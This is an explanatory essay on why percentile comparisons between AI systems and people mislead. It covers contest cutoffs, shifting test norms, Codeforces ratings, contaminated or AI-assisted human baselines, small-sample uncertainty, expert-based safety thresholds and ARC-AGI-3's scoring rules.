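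A perfect score on only six problems doesn't establish that a system is reliable. If a system solves each problem with probability r, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect score is r⁶, which is 94 percent for r = 0.99 and 53 percent for r = 0.90. A system with r = 0.90 fails ten times as often on any one problem as a system with r = 0.99, yet it would still get a perfect score about half the time.

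Harder tests can still separate these systems. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) presents a system built mainly on GPT-5.6 that solved all six 2026 IMO problems but only 251 of the 304 tasks in Lean-Eval, a harder set of computer-checked proofs. GPT-5.6's official Lean-Eval result was 112 tasks. These counts don't rank either system against people.

### Programming contests, individual and team

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, awards medals in much the same way. The IOI lists 330 contestants in 2025, with 28 golds, 55 silvers and 82 bronzes, so exactly half the field won a medal and 8.5 percent won gold. The cutoffs also vary from year to year. Gold required 438.30 of 600 points in 2025 and 361.12 in 2026, so a score of 400 would have earned silver in 2025 and gold in 2026.

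*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that an AI system called Ultra-CC scored 535.4 out of 600 during the 2026 IOI, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The system in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* scored the full 600 on the same problems. Both systems are at the 100th percentile of the 2026 contestants, although their scores are almost 65 points apart, because a percentile can't rise any further once a system has beaten everyone in the field.

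First place was also less secure than it appears from a single score. In five later runs of a more general version of Ultra-CC's method, scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, and the lowest was below the best human's score. That spread is substantial in points, but dropping from first to second place would lower the percentile by only a fraction of a point.

At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main programming contest for universities, teams of three students share one computer. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 final and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The system outranked every team, which is a stronger result than outranking the same students working alone.

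The difference between teams and individuals matters more for a system in the middle of the field. Suppose three students each have an independent 50 percent chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one solves it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. An AI system that solved 70 percent of such problems would beat each student but lose to the team, so its percentile would be much lower among teams than among individuals. In practice, sharing a computer and running out of time would reduce the team's advantage.

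Real IMO scores also show how much pooling answers can add. In 2026, the best two members of one national team scored 29 points each. One solved the third problem but not the second, and the other did the reverse. If the team could have submitted its best answer to each problem, it would have scored 36 points. The IMO's rules forbid this because contestants must work independently.

It is unclear whether an AI system should count as one contestant or as a team. Nvidia's IMO entry used three versions of a model, which together wrote 384 proof attempts per problem in the first round alone. Two versions then judged the attempts, and all three helped choose the proof to submit. Nvidia compared the result with the gold cutoff for individuals. The IMO has no human percentiles for groups that pool their answers.

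## When the comparison group changes every year

The AFQT compares everyone with the same sample of young people, tested in 1997, while the IMO ranks contestants only against others in the same year's contest. The main US tests for graduate school, the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), and for law school, the LSAT, fall between the two. They compare each candidate with everyone who took the test in three recent years. The test makers update this group annually, dropping the oldest year and adding a new one.

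The AFQT has *frozen norms*, which stay the same until the test maker replaces them. The GRE and the LSAT have *rolling norms*, which the test maker recomputes from recent participants. For a score s reported in year T, the rolling percentile is

P(s, T) = 100 × (scores below s in the three-year window for T) / (all scores in that window)

Rolling norms prevent most norm drift, but they make percentiles from different years hard to compare. An AI system can seem to get better or worse just because its developers used a newer norm table.

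Rolling norms also lag slightly. GRE score reports for 2026–27 base percentiles on people who took the test between July 2022 and June 2025, according to a guide from the test-preparation company Clever Academy. A percentile reported in June 2027 therefore compares the candidate with people who tested two to five years earlier.

### A GRE score that lost 25 percentile points

ETS, which runs the GRE, scores the Verbal and Quantitative sections from 130 to 170 and the Writing section from 0 to 6. Each figure in the next table is the percentage of test-takers who scored lower. The figures come from ETS (2016) for the earliest window and from ETS's *GRE General Test Interpretive Data* (2018 and 2025) for the middle and latest windows, respectively.

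| Score | July 2012–June 2015 | July 2014–June 2017 | July 2021–June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative 163 | 85 | 83 | 60 |
| Quantitative 160 | 76 | 74 | 50 |
| Quantitative 150 | 39 | 38 | 24 |
| Verbal 163 | 92 | 93 | 91 |
| Verbal 150 | 47 | 47 | 39 |
| Writing 4.0 | 59 | 59 | 63 |

A Quantitative score of 163 fell from the top 15 percent to the top 40 percent over this period. If the equating is sound, that score represents the same mathematical skill throughout. The percentile rank of a Writing score of 4.0 rose four points over the same years.

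The mean Quantitative score rose from 152.5 to 157.6, but that explains only part of the fall. A bell curve with the latest mean and standard deviation would put 163 at about the 70th percentile, not the 60th. Scores have bunched at the top of the scale, and the share of test-takers with a perfect 170 rose from 3 to 9 percent. By ETS's counting rule, nobody can now be above the 91st percentile on this section.

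The tables don't show whether similar candidates got better at mathematics or different people started taking the test. A change in who took the test probably explains at least part of the difference. The number of Quantitative test-takers fell by 45 percent, from about 1.7 million to 930,000, and a general rise in ability would probably have raised Verbal scores by more than the one point they gained.

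### Updating GPT-4's exam percentiles

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 lists percentiles for more than two dozen exams besides the bar exam. OpenAI says it used the most recent available score distributions. For the GRE, it cited a 2021 page from the test-preparation company Magoosh. The report's references include no table for the LSAT, so the date of the LSAT score distribution is unknown.

The table below shows the percentiles for the same scores from newer official tables. The GRE figures are from the latest window above. The LSAT figures are from the *LSAT Percentile Table* published by the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the test, and cover the testing years from 2023–24 to 2025–26.

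| Exam | System | Score | OpenAI's percentile | Newer table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Quantitative | GPT-4 | 163 | 80th | 60th |
| GRE Quantitative | GPT-3.5 | 147 | 25th | 17th |
| GRE Verbal | GPT-4 | 169 | 99th | 99th |
| GRE Verbal | GPT-3.5 | 154 | 63rd | 60th |
| GRE Writing | Both | 4 | 54th | 63rd |
| LSAT | GPT-4 | 163 | 88th | 80th |
| LSAT | GPT-3.5 | 149 | 40th | 33rd |

The GRE Quantitative figure was out of date when OpenAI published it. GPT-4 answered the multiple-choice questions in March 2023, near the middle of the July 2021 to June 2024 window. The 60th percentile compares GPT-4 with people who took the GRE around the same time, while the 80th compares it with an earlier group. (One heading in the ETS document gives the dates as July 2020 to June 2023, but that window also includes March 2023.) OpenAI could not have used the ETS table because the window had not yet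 closed.

Newer norms also change the apparent progress between models. In OpenAI's report, GPT-4 was 55 percentile points ahead of GPT-3.5 on GRE Quantitative. On the newer table, the same scores are only 43 points apart. A new model would now need a 168 to get the percentile that OpenAI reported for GPT-4's 163. If a developer reported a 166 with its current percentile, the 71st, its model would look weaker than GPT-4 despite the higher score.

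The LSAT comparison is less straightforward because the newer table covers only people who tested after GPT-4's release. LSAC reports that the number of test-takers rose sharply in 2020–21, fell the next year and reached an all-time high in 2024–25, so the comparison group may have changed substantially. LSAC's percentiles are also based on scores rather than people, so someone who takes the test three times can appear in the table three times.

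A newer table would not fix the problems with some of OpenAI's other percentiles. OpenAI converted GRE answers to scores by multiplying the share of right answers by 40 and adding 130, so a 163 means 82.5 percent right. That formula can't adjust for an unusually easy or hard set of questions, and one point above or below that score now changes the percentile by three. For the 2022 AMC 10 and AMC 12 mathematics contests, OpenAI used score distributions from November 2021, when contestants answered different questions. It reported wide percentile ranges and warned that they were uncertain.

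Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which US high school students take for college credit, are scored from 1 to 5. GPT-4 got a 5 in AP Biology, as did about 15 percent of test-takers, so OpenAI placed it between the 85th and 100th percentiles. If 20 percent of students got a 5 in a later year, the same score would place it between the 80th and 100th.

### The SAT's two percentiles and its new scale

GPT-4 also scored 700 out of 800 on SAT Math, which OpenAI put at the 89th percentile of test-takers. The College Board, which runs the SAT, publishes two percentiles for each score. The *user percentile* compares a student with recent high school graduates who took the SAT. The *nationally representative percentile* estimates the student's rank among all US 11th and 12th graders, including those who never take the test. The national percentile is usually higher, because students who skip the SAT would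 tend to score lower. There is a similar difference on the AFQT between military applicants and all young people.

The College Board changed the SAT's reference population in 1995, in what it called a *recentering*. It had set the old scale in 1941 so that the average test-taker scored 500 on each section. Over the following decades, many more students, with more varied schooling, took the test, and by the early 1990s the averages had fallen to about 425 in verbal and a little under 480 in math. The College Board reset both averages to about 500, using students who graduated in 1990, so a performance that had earned 500 on the verbal section now earned 580.

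The AFQT's new norms in 2004 changed where many applicants ranked. Recentering the SAT raised most students' scores without changing their ranks, because SAT percentiles already used recent students. Anyone who compared SAT scores from 1994 and 1996 without converting them would have mistaken the change in scale for a large improvement.

An AI system can help separate changes in an exam from changes in its test-takers. *GPT takes the SAT* (2024) gave language models SAT exams from different years and compared their scores with students' scores. If an unchanged model scores higher on a later exam, the questions have probably become easier for it. The method can show whether an exam became easier for students only if questions that become easier for the model also become easier for them, and if the model did not see more of one year's questions in training.

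### How AlphaCode was both average and in the top 28 percent

AlphaCode, a system from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), wrote programs to solve contest problems. DeepMind (2022) announced that AlphaCode's estimated rank was within the top 54 percent of participants in programming competitions, slightly below the middle. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) gives that figure as 54.3 percent but also puts AlphaCode's rating in the top 28 percent of users. Both figures come from the same ten contests on Codeforces, a website that runs programming competitions.

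DeepMind simulated AlphaCode's entry in every Codeforces contest from December 2021 with more than 5,000 participants, after the contests had ended. It worked out where AlphaCode would have placed on each official scoreboard, and repeated the process three times. On average, 54.3 percent of the participants did better. That figure ranged from 20.9 percent in AlphaCode's best contest to 73.9 percent in its worst.

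To calculate the "top 28 percent" figure, DeepMind converted those placings into a Codeforces rating. As in chess, contestants gain points when they finish higher than their rating predicts and lose points when they finish lower. AlphaCode's estimated rating was 1238, which DeepMind compared with the ratings of everyone who had entered a contest in the previous six months.

A contest's entrants are a different group from the site's active users, because frequent competitors enter many contests but appear only once in a list of users. Suppose 100 people are active during ten contests. Forty regulars enter all ten, and 60 occasional contestants enter one each. If AlphaCode is better than 15 of the regulars and 57 of the occasional contestants, it beats 72 of the 100 and is in the top 28 percent of active users.

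An average contest in this example has 46 entrants, made up of all 40 regulars and six occasional contestants. AlphaCode beats 15 of the regulars and, on average, 5.7 of the six occasional contestants. That is 45 percent of the field, so it ranks in the top 55 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show that a difference in how often people compete could produce both of DeepMind's figures.

The way Codeforces rates new accounts may also have contributed. A new account starts with a rating of 1400 in the site's calculations but a displayed rating of 0, according to the site's founder, Mike Mirzayanov. Over the first six contests, Codeforces adds 500, 350, 250, 150, 100 and 50 points to the displayed rating, on top of the usual gains and losses. A newcomer who performs exactly at the 1400 level will therefore have a displayed rating of 500 after one contest, 1100 after three and 1250 after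 four. If DeepMind used displayed ratings, AlphaCode's 1238 would have outranked this newcomer for the first three contests, even though the site's calculations rated the newcomer higher.

A later count, compiled in March 2024 by the Codeforces user 123gjweq2, left out newcomers. It covered 89,352 people who had competed in the previous six months and had entered at least six contests. The median rating was 1143, and 55 percent were in the lowest band, below 1200. A rating of 1238 would have been just outside the top 40 percent of that group. Changes on the site between 2021 and 2024 could explain part of the difference from 28 percent.

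AlphaCode's ranking in the contests also depended on assumptions about speed, since contestants lose points for slow answers. DeepMind's simulation used 7,500 specialized chips. On average, AlphaCode would have ranked in the top 48.4 percent if it had submitted its answers as early as possible, and in the top 77.2 percent if as late as possible.

The "top 54 percent" figure better estimates how AlphaCode would do in a typical large Codeforces contest, while "top 28 percent" is its standing among people who use the site. Neither is a percentile among programmers in general, and the paper calls the site's users "a small and selected subset of all programmers".

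### Later claims and drifting ratings

Other developers have also used Codeforces ratings, but their methods differ too much for the results to form a single series. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a rating of 392 in 2023, below the 5th percentile. That is far lower than AlphaCode's 1238, partly because OpenAI averaged ratings from separate simulated contests, and in roughly half of them the model solved nothing and got a rating of 0. The other half must have averaged nearly 800. AlphaCode could also generate and test more programs before submitting.

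In 2024, OpenAI's o1 model reached a rating of 1807 in simulated contests, ahead of 93 percent of Codeforces users, The Decoder reported. That is plausible, since a rating of 1900 was at the 94th percentile in the March 2024 count. Above that level, percentiles separate systems poorly. A rating of 2400 was at the 99.2nd percentile and 3000 was at the 99.93rd, so about 700 people were rated above 2400 and about 60 above 3000.

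*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) estimates ratings from individual problems rather than contest placings. Codeforces gives each problem a difficulty rating d, chosen so that a contestant with the same rating has a 50 percent chance of solving it. In the usual form of the Elo model, which chess also uses, someone with a rating of r solves the problem with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

A Codeforces contestant rated 1800 would solve about 9 percent of problems rated 2200. The researchers find the rating that best fits a model's successes and failures, then look up its percentile in a table of Codeforces users. This corrects for the difficulty of the problems, but the percentile still depends on the date of the table.

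Codeforces ratings measure only how well someone does against other people on the site, whereas equated GRE scores are tied to a fixed level of skill. If everyone on Codeforces improved equally, nobody's rating would change, and a rating of 1238 would represent more skill than before.

The site's rules can also make ratings drift. People mostly win points from one another, so the average depends heavily on how many points newcomers start with. When Codeforces introduced its system for new accounts, it also lowered their starting rating from 1500, which would tend to reduce the average over time.

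There is little direct evidence of drift. In *Rating deflation in 2020 Div. 2*, a post on the site, Jarekczek (2022) describes returning after four years to find that his rating was falling. He looked at other players' charts and noticed that one man, who had entered 777 rounds, seemed to have dropped about 150 points in 2020. A drop in one player's rating could come from a change in the scale or a change in the player. A better study would follow thousands of regular contestants and give some of them old problems to solve.

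The Japanese contest site AtCoder decided to raise newcomers' starting internal rating from 800 to 1200, its first such change in six years. AtCoder's *Updating the Internal Rating for First-Time Participants* says that newcomers have probably become stronger, partly because of better learning materials and more experience in overseas contests. The change is close to a renorming, although AtCoder relied on contest results and a simulation of future ratings, not on a new sample of people.

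### AI agents on old Kaggle leaderboards

Kaggle is a website that hosts data science competitions. Teams build predictive models, and the site ranks them by accuracy on answers it has withheld. OpenAI's MLE-bench, released in 2024, has AI agents attempt 75 past Kaggle competitions. OpenAI compares each agent's result with the human leaderboard and counts a medal if the result would have earned one. In a competition with 1,000 or more teams, a result in the top 10 percent earns at least a bronze medal.

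These leaderboards are fixed norms. Human teams can't re-enter an old competition with today's methods, but an AI agent can use software and pretrained models released since. Suppose better tools would improve every team's result by 1.28 standard deviations. An agent at the 90th percentile of the original leaderboard, enough for a bronze medal at the time, would then be only at the 50th percentile of the same teams using current tools.

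Yao (2026), in *Stranded Credentials*, examined 444,698 Kaggle participations from 2010 to 2026 and found that a medal loses nearly all its power to predict a competitor's performance after the first year. An agent's score that would have won a medal in 2018 is therefore weak evidence that the agent would match the same medalists now. Yao's result concerns individual competitors, so it doesn't measure how far the general standard has risen.

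An AI system may also have seen the answers to old competitions in training, since many Kaggle winners publish their methods. DeepMind checked for a similar problem in programming by submitting solutions from AlphaCode's training problems to a separate set of test problems. When it divided the problems at random, these copied solutions solved 4.1 percent of the test problems. When all the training data was older than the test problems, they solved none. A medal on an old leaderboard is more convincing if the agent's training data ends before the competition, but such an agent also lacks most of the newer methods.

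### When the people in the comparison use AI

A more recent problem is that some of the "human" results may come from AI. In September 2024, Mirzayanov announced a Codeforces rule that lets contestants use AI for routine code but not for the main idea of a solution. Enforcement relies partly on finding contestants with matching code, which can catch people who submit the same AI-generated program but also people who copy from each other.

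Codeforces users have tried to estimate how common the cheating is. After the site's Good Bye 2025 contest, a contestant named ink65536 rose from 3,141st place to 3,017th when the organizers disqualified others. At least 124 of the people ranked above ink65536, or about 4 percent, were disqualified. ink65536 attributed all of these removals to AI, but the change in rank can't establish the cause.

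The true share of AI users could also be higher than 4 percent. chenhongrui (2025) points out in *A Concern Regarding AI* that contestants who read an AI system's approach and then write the code themselves may never be caught. These posts don't show how many contestants do this.

Even a small share of undetected AI users can distort the top of a distribution. Suppose a fraction a of the group uses AI and all of them score higher than s. If s would be at percentile P among people working alone, its percentile in the mixed group is

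P′ = (1 − a) × P

| Percentile among people working alone | If 4 percent use AI | If 20 percent use AI | If 50 percent use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 48th | 40th | 25th |
| 70th | 67th | 56th | 35th |
| 99th | 95th | 79th | 50th |

If 4 percent of people use AI, a score that was at the 70th percentile falls only to about the 67th. But the number of people above the old 99th-percentile score rises from 10 per 1,000 to about 50. These changes are smaller if AI helps people only a little, or if many of those who use it would have beaten the score anyway.

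AI systems would rank lower against a group of people, some of whom use AI, than against people working alone. The same could happen with students who do assignments at home, or with people paid to take tests online, if nobody supervises them. We can't tell from the Codeforces figures how many of these people use AI, because Codeforces contestants have different incentives and face different rules. Supervised exams such as the AFQT are much less likely to have this problem.

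A ranking can still identify strong competitors after they start using AI, even if it no longer shows what they can do without help. Yao found that recent Kaggle medals kept most of their power to predict performance after generative AI arrived. Perhaps the same people remained the best, or perhaps the medals now partly measure how well competitors use AI.

Older norms are useful for comparing an AI system with people working alone, because no one in the AFQT's 1997 sample could have used a chatbot. But older results also predate better teaching and tools, so a researcher may have to choose between them and recent results that include some AI use.

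Separate contests would avoid that choice if organizers could enforce the rules. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* announced in October 2025 that the site was extending its restrictions on generative AI to its top-level contests, with an exception for translating the problems. *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* describes plans for a "Human Only Division" and a "With AI Division" in the site's long optimization contests. An AI system could then have two percentiles for the same result, one among people working without AI and another among people using it.

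## Human comparison groups recruited for AI tests

Exams and contests come with human scores, but many AI tests use questions that have never appeared in either. To compare a system with people on such a test, a developer has to choose a population, recruit some of its members, test them under the same conditions as the AI system, and decide which of their results to count as "human".

Developers make these choices in very different ways. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, compared a system for visual games and puzzles with human results from four benchmarks:

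| Benchmark | People tested | Result used as "human" |
|---|---|---|
| GameWorld | 2 computer science graduate students | The score of the one who was new to the games |
| BabyVision | 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree | The group's accuracy |
| AI GameStore | 106 people recruited through Prolific, a website for study participants | The median score on each game |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public, about ten per game | The median number of actions among people who finished each level |

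The system beat the human reference on GameWorld and AI GameStore but did worse than the 16 graduates on BabyVision. The GameWorld reference was one person, so beating it is weak evidence about people in general. A system at the 25th percentile of new players would beat a randomly chosen new player about a quarter of the time.

The AFQT's researchers sampled households nationwide, but benchmark developers usually rely on volunteers, who may differ from other people in ways nobody has measured. Volunteers who take the tests online may also get help from AI, as some Codeforces contestants do.

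### Common faults and a reporting standard

A 2025 review led by Kevin Wei found widespread problems in human baselines. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists three of them: developers tested few people or whoever was easy to reach, gave people and AI systems different sets of questions, and did not report uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites the same review for another problem, that companies describe a model as "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were.

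The easiest fault to fix is comparing an AI model with humans on different sets of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virus laboratories, and many of its 279 questions include images. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an AI model's results on only the 107 text questions and compares them with experts' accuracy on those questions, 21.1 percent. Experts' accuracy on the whole test would have been the wrong comparison if the image questions were harder or easier than the text questions.

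McCaslin and colleagues propose a standard, STREAM, for the reports that companies publish about new models. It covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge and has 28 criteria, each worth one point, half a point or nothing. A company that used a human baseline should report:

- who took part and how it recruited them
- how they scored, and how their test differed from the AI system's
- how it elicited their performance.

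A company without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another point of comparison. All of this has to be in the company's own report. A company doesn't meet the criteria if it leaves out human results that the test's creators published in a separate paper.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences. It recommends that companies copy one another's best practices, which would be an easy improvement.

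STREAM grades only how a test is reported, as McCaslin and colleagues stress. A company that tested five of its own employees could get full marks for describing them accurately. The description would at least let readers see that the comparison was poor.

### What a sample of 30 people can show

Suppose a model beats 21 of 30 people, or 70 percent. Its developer might then announce that it is in the top 30 percent. But a different 30 people from the same population would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, runs from the lower to the upper value of

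(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where n is the number of people tested, p is the share the model beat, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With n = 30 and p = 0.70, it runs from 52 to 83 percent. The model could be anywhere from the top 17 to the top 48 percent of the population, even if the 30 people were a random sample.

| People tested | 95% interval if the model beats 70 percent of them | 95% interval if it beats all of them |
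|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40–89% | 72–100% |
| 30 | 52–83% | 89–100% |
| 100 | 60–78% | 96–100% |
| 1,000 | 67–73% | 99.6–100% |

A developer would need about 320 people to place a model at the 70th percentile, give or take 5 points. The last column shows why "better than every expert we tested" can be a modest claim. If a model beats all ten experts tested, more than a quarter of all such experts could still be better than it.

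These intervals account only for random sampling error. If the volunteers are unusually able, testing more of them narrows the interval but does not correct the estimate.

Short tests cause another error, because luck as well as ability affects each person's score. Suppose people's true abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points and luck adds independent variation with the same standard deviation. Their scores then have a standard deviation of about 14. Luck affects a model's score much less if the score is averaged over many tests, while each person is tested once. If a model's true ability is 20 points above the human mean and its averaged score matches that ability, it exceeds the ability of 98 percent of people but outscores only about 92 percent of them.

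### Expert scores as safety thresholds

The small size of a comparison group matters most when a company uses the group to decide whether a model is dangerous. A model that can solve laboratory problems as well as an expert might help someone with little training make a biological weapon.

*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) reports results for 27 language models on eight biology tests, each run ten times. The best score on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test more than quadrupled from models released in November 2022 to those released in April 2025. OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists.

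"Twice as well" compares averages, so it doesn't give the share of experts whom o3 outscored. If the experts averaged 21 percent, o3 would have scored about 42 percent. If experts' scores roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, that score is at about the 98th percentile of experts. If the standard deviation is 15 points, it is at about the 92nd, with four times as many experts ahead of o3.

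Calculating a model's percentile among experts requires each expert's individual score. It also requires a fair way to compare experts who answered different questions, as they are likely to in a field as specialized as virology. One solution is to compare the model with each expert on only the questions that expert answered, then calculate the share of experts it beat. The confidence interval for that share depends on the number of experts, even if the test has many questions.

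Companies can also use experts' scores to set a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) treats that model as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, a classification that activates extra safeguards. Suppose a company activated such safeguards whenever a model scored above the 80th percentile of ten biologists, meaning the eighth-lowest of their ten scores. Where would that score rank among all comparable biologists?

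It falls below the population's percentile x whenever at least eight of the ten recruits do. If x is a proportion between 0 and 1, the probability is

45x⁸(1 − x)² + 10x⁹(1 − x) + x¹⁰

This is 2.5 percent at x = 0.44 and 97.5 percent at x = 0.93. The score intended to mark the 80th percentile could therefore be anywhere from about the 44th to the 93rd.

| Experts tested | Where their 80th percentile could fall among all such experts (95% interval) |
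|---|---|
| 10 | 44th–93rd |
| 30 | 61st–90th |
| 100 | 71st–87th |

A threshold that is too low inconveniences some users by bringing in safeguards early, but one that is too high lets a company release a model that has passed the intended level without safeguards. With ten experts, there is about a 32 percent chance that the threshold is too high. A cautious company could instead use the sixth-lowest score, which has a 97 percent chance of being at or below the true 80th percentile.

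The model's own score is also uncertain. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal more ability. It also carried over the "High" classification from GPT-5.2 Thinking, which is a sensible response to this uncertainty because the safeguards then don't depend on whether the new model scores just above or below a threshold.

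For some safety decisions, novices are a better comparison group than experts. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60 percent on an easy multiple-choice test. If a model scores lower, the company has strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level laboratory skills. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has those skills, so more tests are needed. In their standard, McCaslin and colleagues also ask companies to state whether they chose such thresholds before or after seeing the results, which makes it harder to move a threshold to suit a model.

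### Which player counts as "human" in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of 135 small games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. An AI system's score on a level it finishes is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where h is the number of actions that the human reference player took and a is the number that the AI took. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the reference player gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and no game's total can exceed 100 percent.

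When the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, h came from the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation switched to the median player on April 14, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). It explains in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that a lucky early choice could make the second-best result on a level too hard to match. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 percent, so that one poor level would do less damage to a good overall result.

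Suppose the second-best player finished a level in 30 actions and the median player in 45. The same AI performance then gets these scores:

| AI's actions | Score under the launch rule | Score under the revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 90 | 11% | 25% |
| 60 | 25% | 56% |
| 45 | 44% | 100% |
| 30 | 100% | 115% |

In this example, the new reference multiplies the score by 2.25 until it reaches the cap. ARC Prize put the actual effect of its changes at only about half a percentage point. But the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 0.50 percent, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report. Doubling a score that low adds only half a percentage point, and a model in the middle of the scale would have gained far more.

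ARC Prize's revised reference is the median player among only those who finished a level, so it still does not represent the typical participant. If an even number finish, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle players. The reference is therefore the third-fastest of four finishers, but the second-fastest of two or three, as under the old rule.

The public game sp80 shows the difference between the reference player and the median participant. Twelve people tried it. Three finished the fifth level and two finished all six, so the reference player is still the second-best on the last two levels. Those levels carry 52 percent of the weight. The median participant finished two levels, and the scoring rule would have capped that person's score at 14 percent, however efficiently they played.

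Across the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. The foundation's claim that ARC-AGI-3 is "100% solvable by humans" means that at least two people finished each game. The private games are harder, so their completion rate is probably lower.

An earlier set of ARC puzzles has the same gap between what one person can do and what a group can do. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a study of 1,729 online workers who solved 64 percent of the public evaluation puzzles on average. At least one of the ten workers assigned to each puzzle solved 99 percent of them. If each person has a 37 percent chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of ten solves it is

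1 − 0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.99

so a puzzle that defeats most people can easily count as solvable by humans.

The foundation also used its human tests to select the games, keeping a game only if at least two people finished it. If ten people try a game that only one person in five can finish, there is a 62 percent chance that at least two will finish it. Games on which the testers happened to do well were therefore more likely to be kept, and a new group of players would probably do somewhat worse on them.

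The testers came from the general public. They earned about $130 for a 90-minute visit to a center in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. ARC Prize accurately describes the roughly ten people per game as a "small uncontrolled panel", but paying people and supervising them in person still makes this a better baseline than many others.

By September 2026, the choice of reference mattered less for the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 percent and says the model beat the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. According to R&D World, the 96 percent refers to levels the model completed in a run with OpenAI's own context-management software. In that run, the model used an average of 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the median player. It would probably have done well under the old rule too, unless the second-best players typically needed less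 than half as many actions as the median.

OpenAI calls this "effectively reaching human parity". The model needed half as many actions as the median successful player, which is better than parity on this measure, and it beat the median on 96 percent of levels. Neither figure is a percentile, because neither gives the share of people the model outperformed. The foundation has published step-by-step records of the human attempts at the public games, so anyone could count how many players the model outperformed on each game. Most games had only ten to fifteen players, so percentiles calculated this way would be very uncertain.

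### Three proposed human populations

Developers could avoid some of this confusion by agreeing on one population. Proposals differ over which one:

| Proposal | Population | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| "Levels of AGI" (2023) | Skilled adults | Levels at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles |
| Burnell and colleagues (2026) | Adults with at least an upper secondary education | A percentile for each of ten cognitive faculties |
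| Romero and colleagues (2026) | Everyone in the world | A level based on the share of people who could answer a question |

Skilled adults are hard to recruit in large numbers. A model would have to beat all of about 35 randomly chosen skilled adults for the 95 percent confidence interval on its percentile to stay at or above the 90th. For the 99th percentile, it would have to beat all of about 380. Each task also needs its own definition of "skilled", and a stricter definition lowers the model's percentile.

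Burnell and colleagues limit their broader population to educated adults because real-world work relies on knowledge and skills that people usually develop fully only as adults and through schooling. People and AI systems would get the same instructions, response format and tools.

Their sample would need to be large. If a model beats 99 percent of 1,000 people, the 95 percent interval runs from 98.2 to 99.5 percent, so the share of people ahead of it is uncertain by a factor of more than three. They considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty in a maximum is difficult to measure. The maximum also tends to rise as a developer tests more people, so a small sample would make the standard easier to meet.

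Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the human median in all ten faculties as matching at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median in all ten, so the description understates how uncommon the system's range of abilities would be. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, one in 11 would be.

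### Estimating how everyone in the world would do

Romero and colleagues want to compare AI with the whole world's population. They assign a level to each question:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of people in the world who would answer correctly, and B is the factor by which that share falls from one level to the next. With B = 10, a question that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, and a question that one in 1,000 could answer is at level 3. The scale separates abilities that look nearly equal as percentiles. For example, the 99.9th and 99.99th percentiles are a full level apart.

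A level describes a question, so it doesn't translate directly into a percentile for the system that answers it. Many people know something that only one person in 1,000 knows, perhaps about their village or their trade, but they aren't all in the top 0.1 percent on a test of general knowledge.

Nobody has given these questions to a sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues therefore start with published results from school tests, reasoning tests and a large British health study. They give a language model a question and its answer, a description of the people who took the test, and the share who got it right. The model estimates what share of people worldwide would get it right, taking into account age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. They also use a language model to rate how much each question requires each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge.

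To check the estimates, they gave language models the results of a subgroup, such as younger participants or one country's students, and asked for the success rate of everyone who took the test. This worked much better on ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, than on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science:

| | ICAR | TIMSS |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the language models' estimates | 3–4 points | 12–16 points |
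| Correlation of those estimates with the true rates | 0.92–0.98 | about 0.5–0.7 |
| Correlation of the subgroups' own rates with the true rates | 0.95 | 0.83 |

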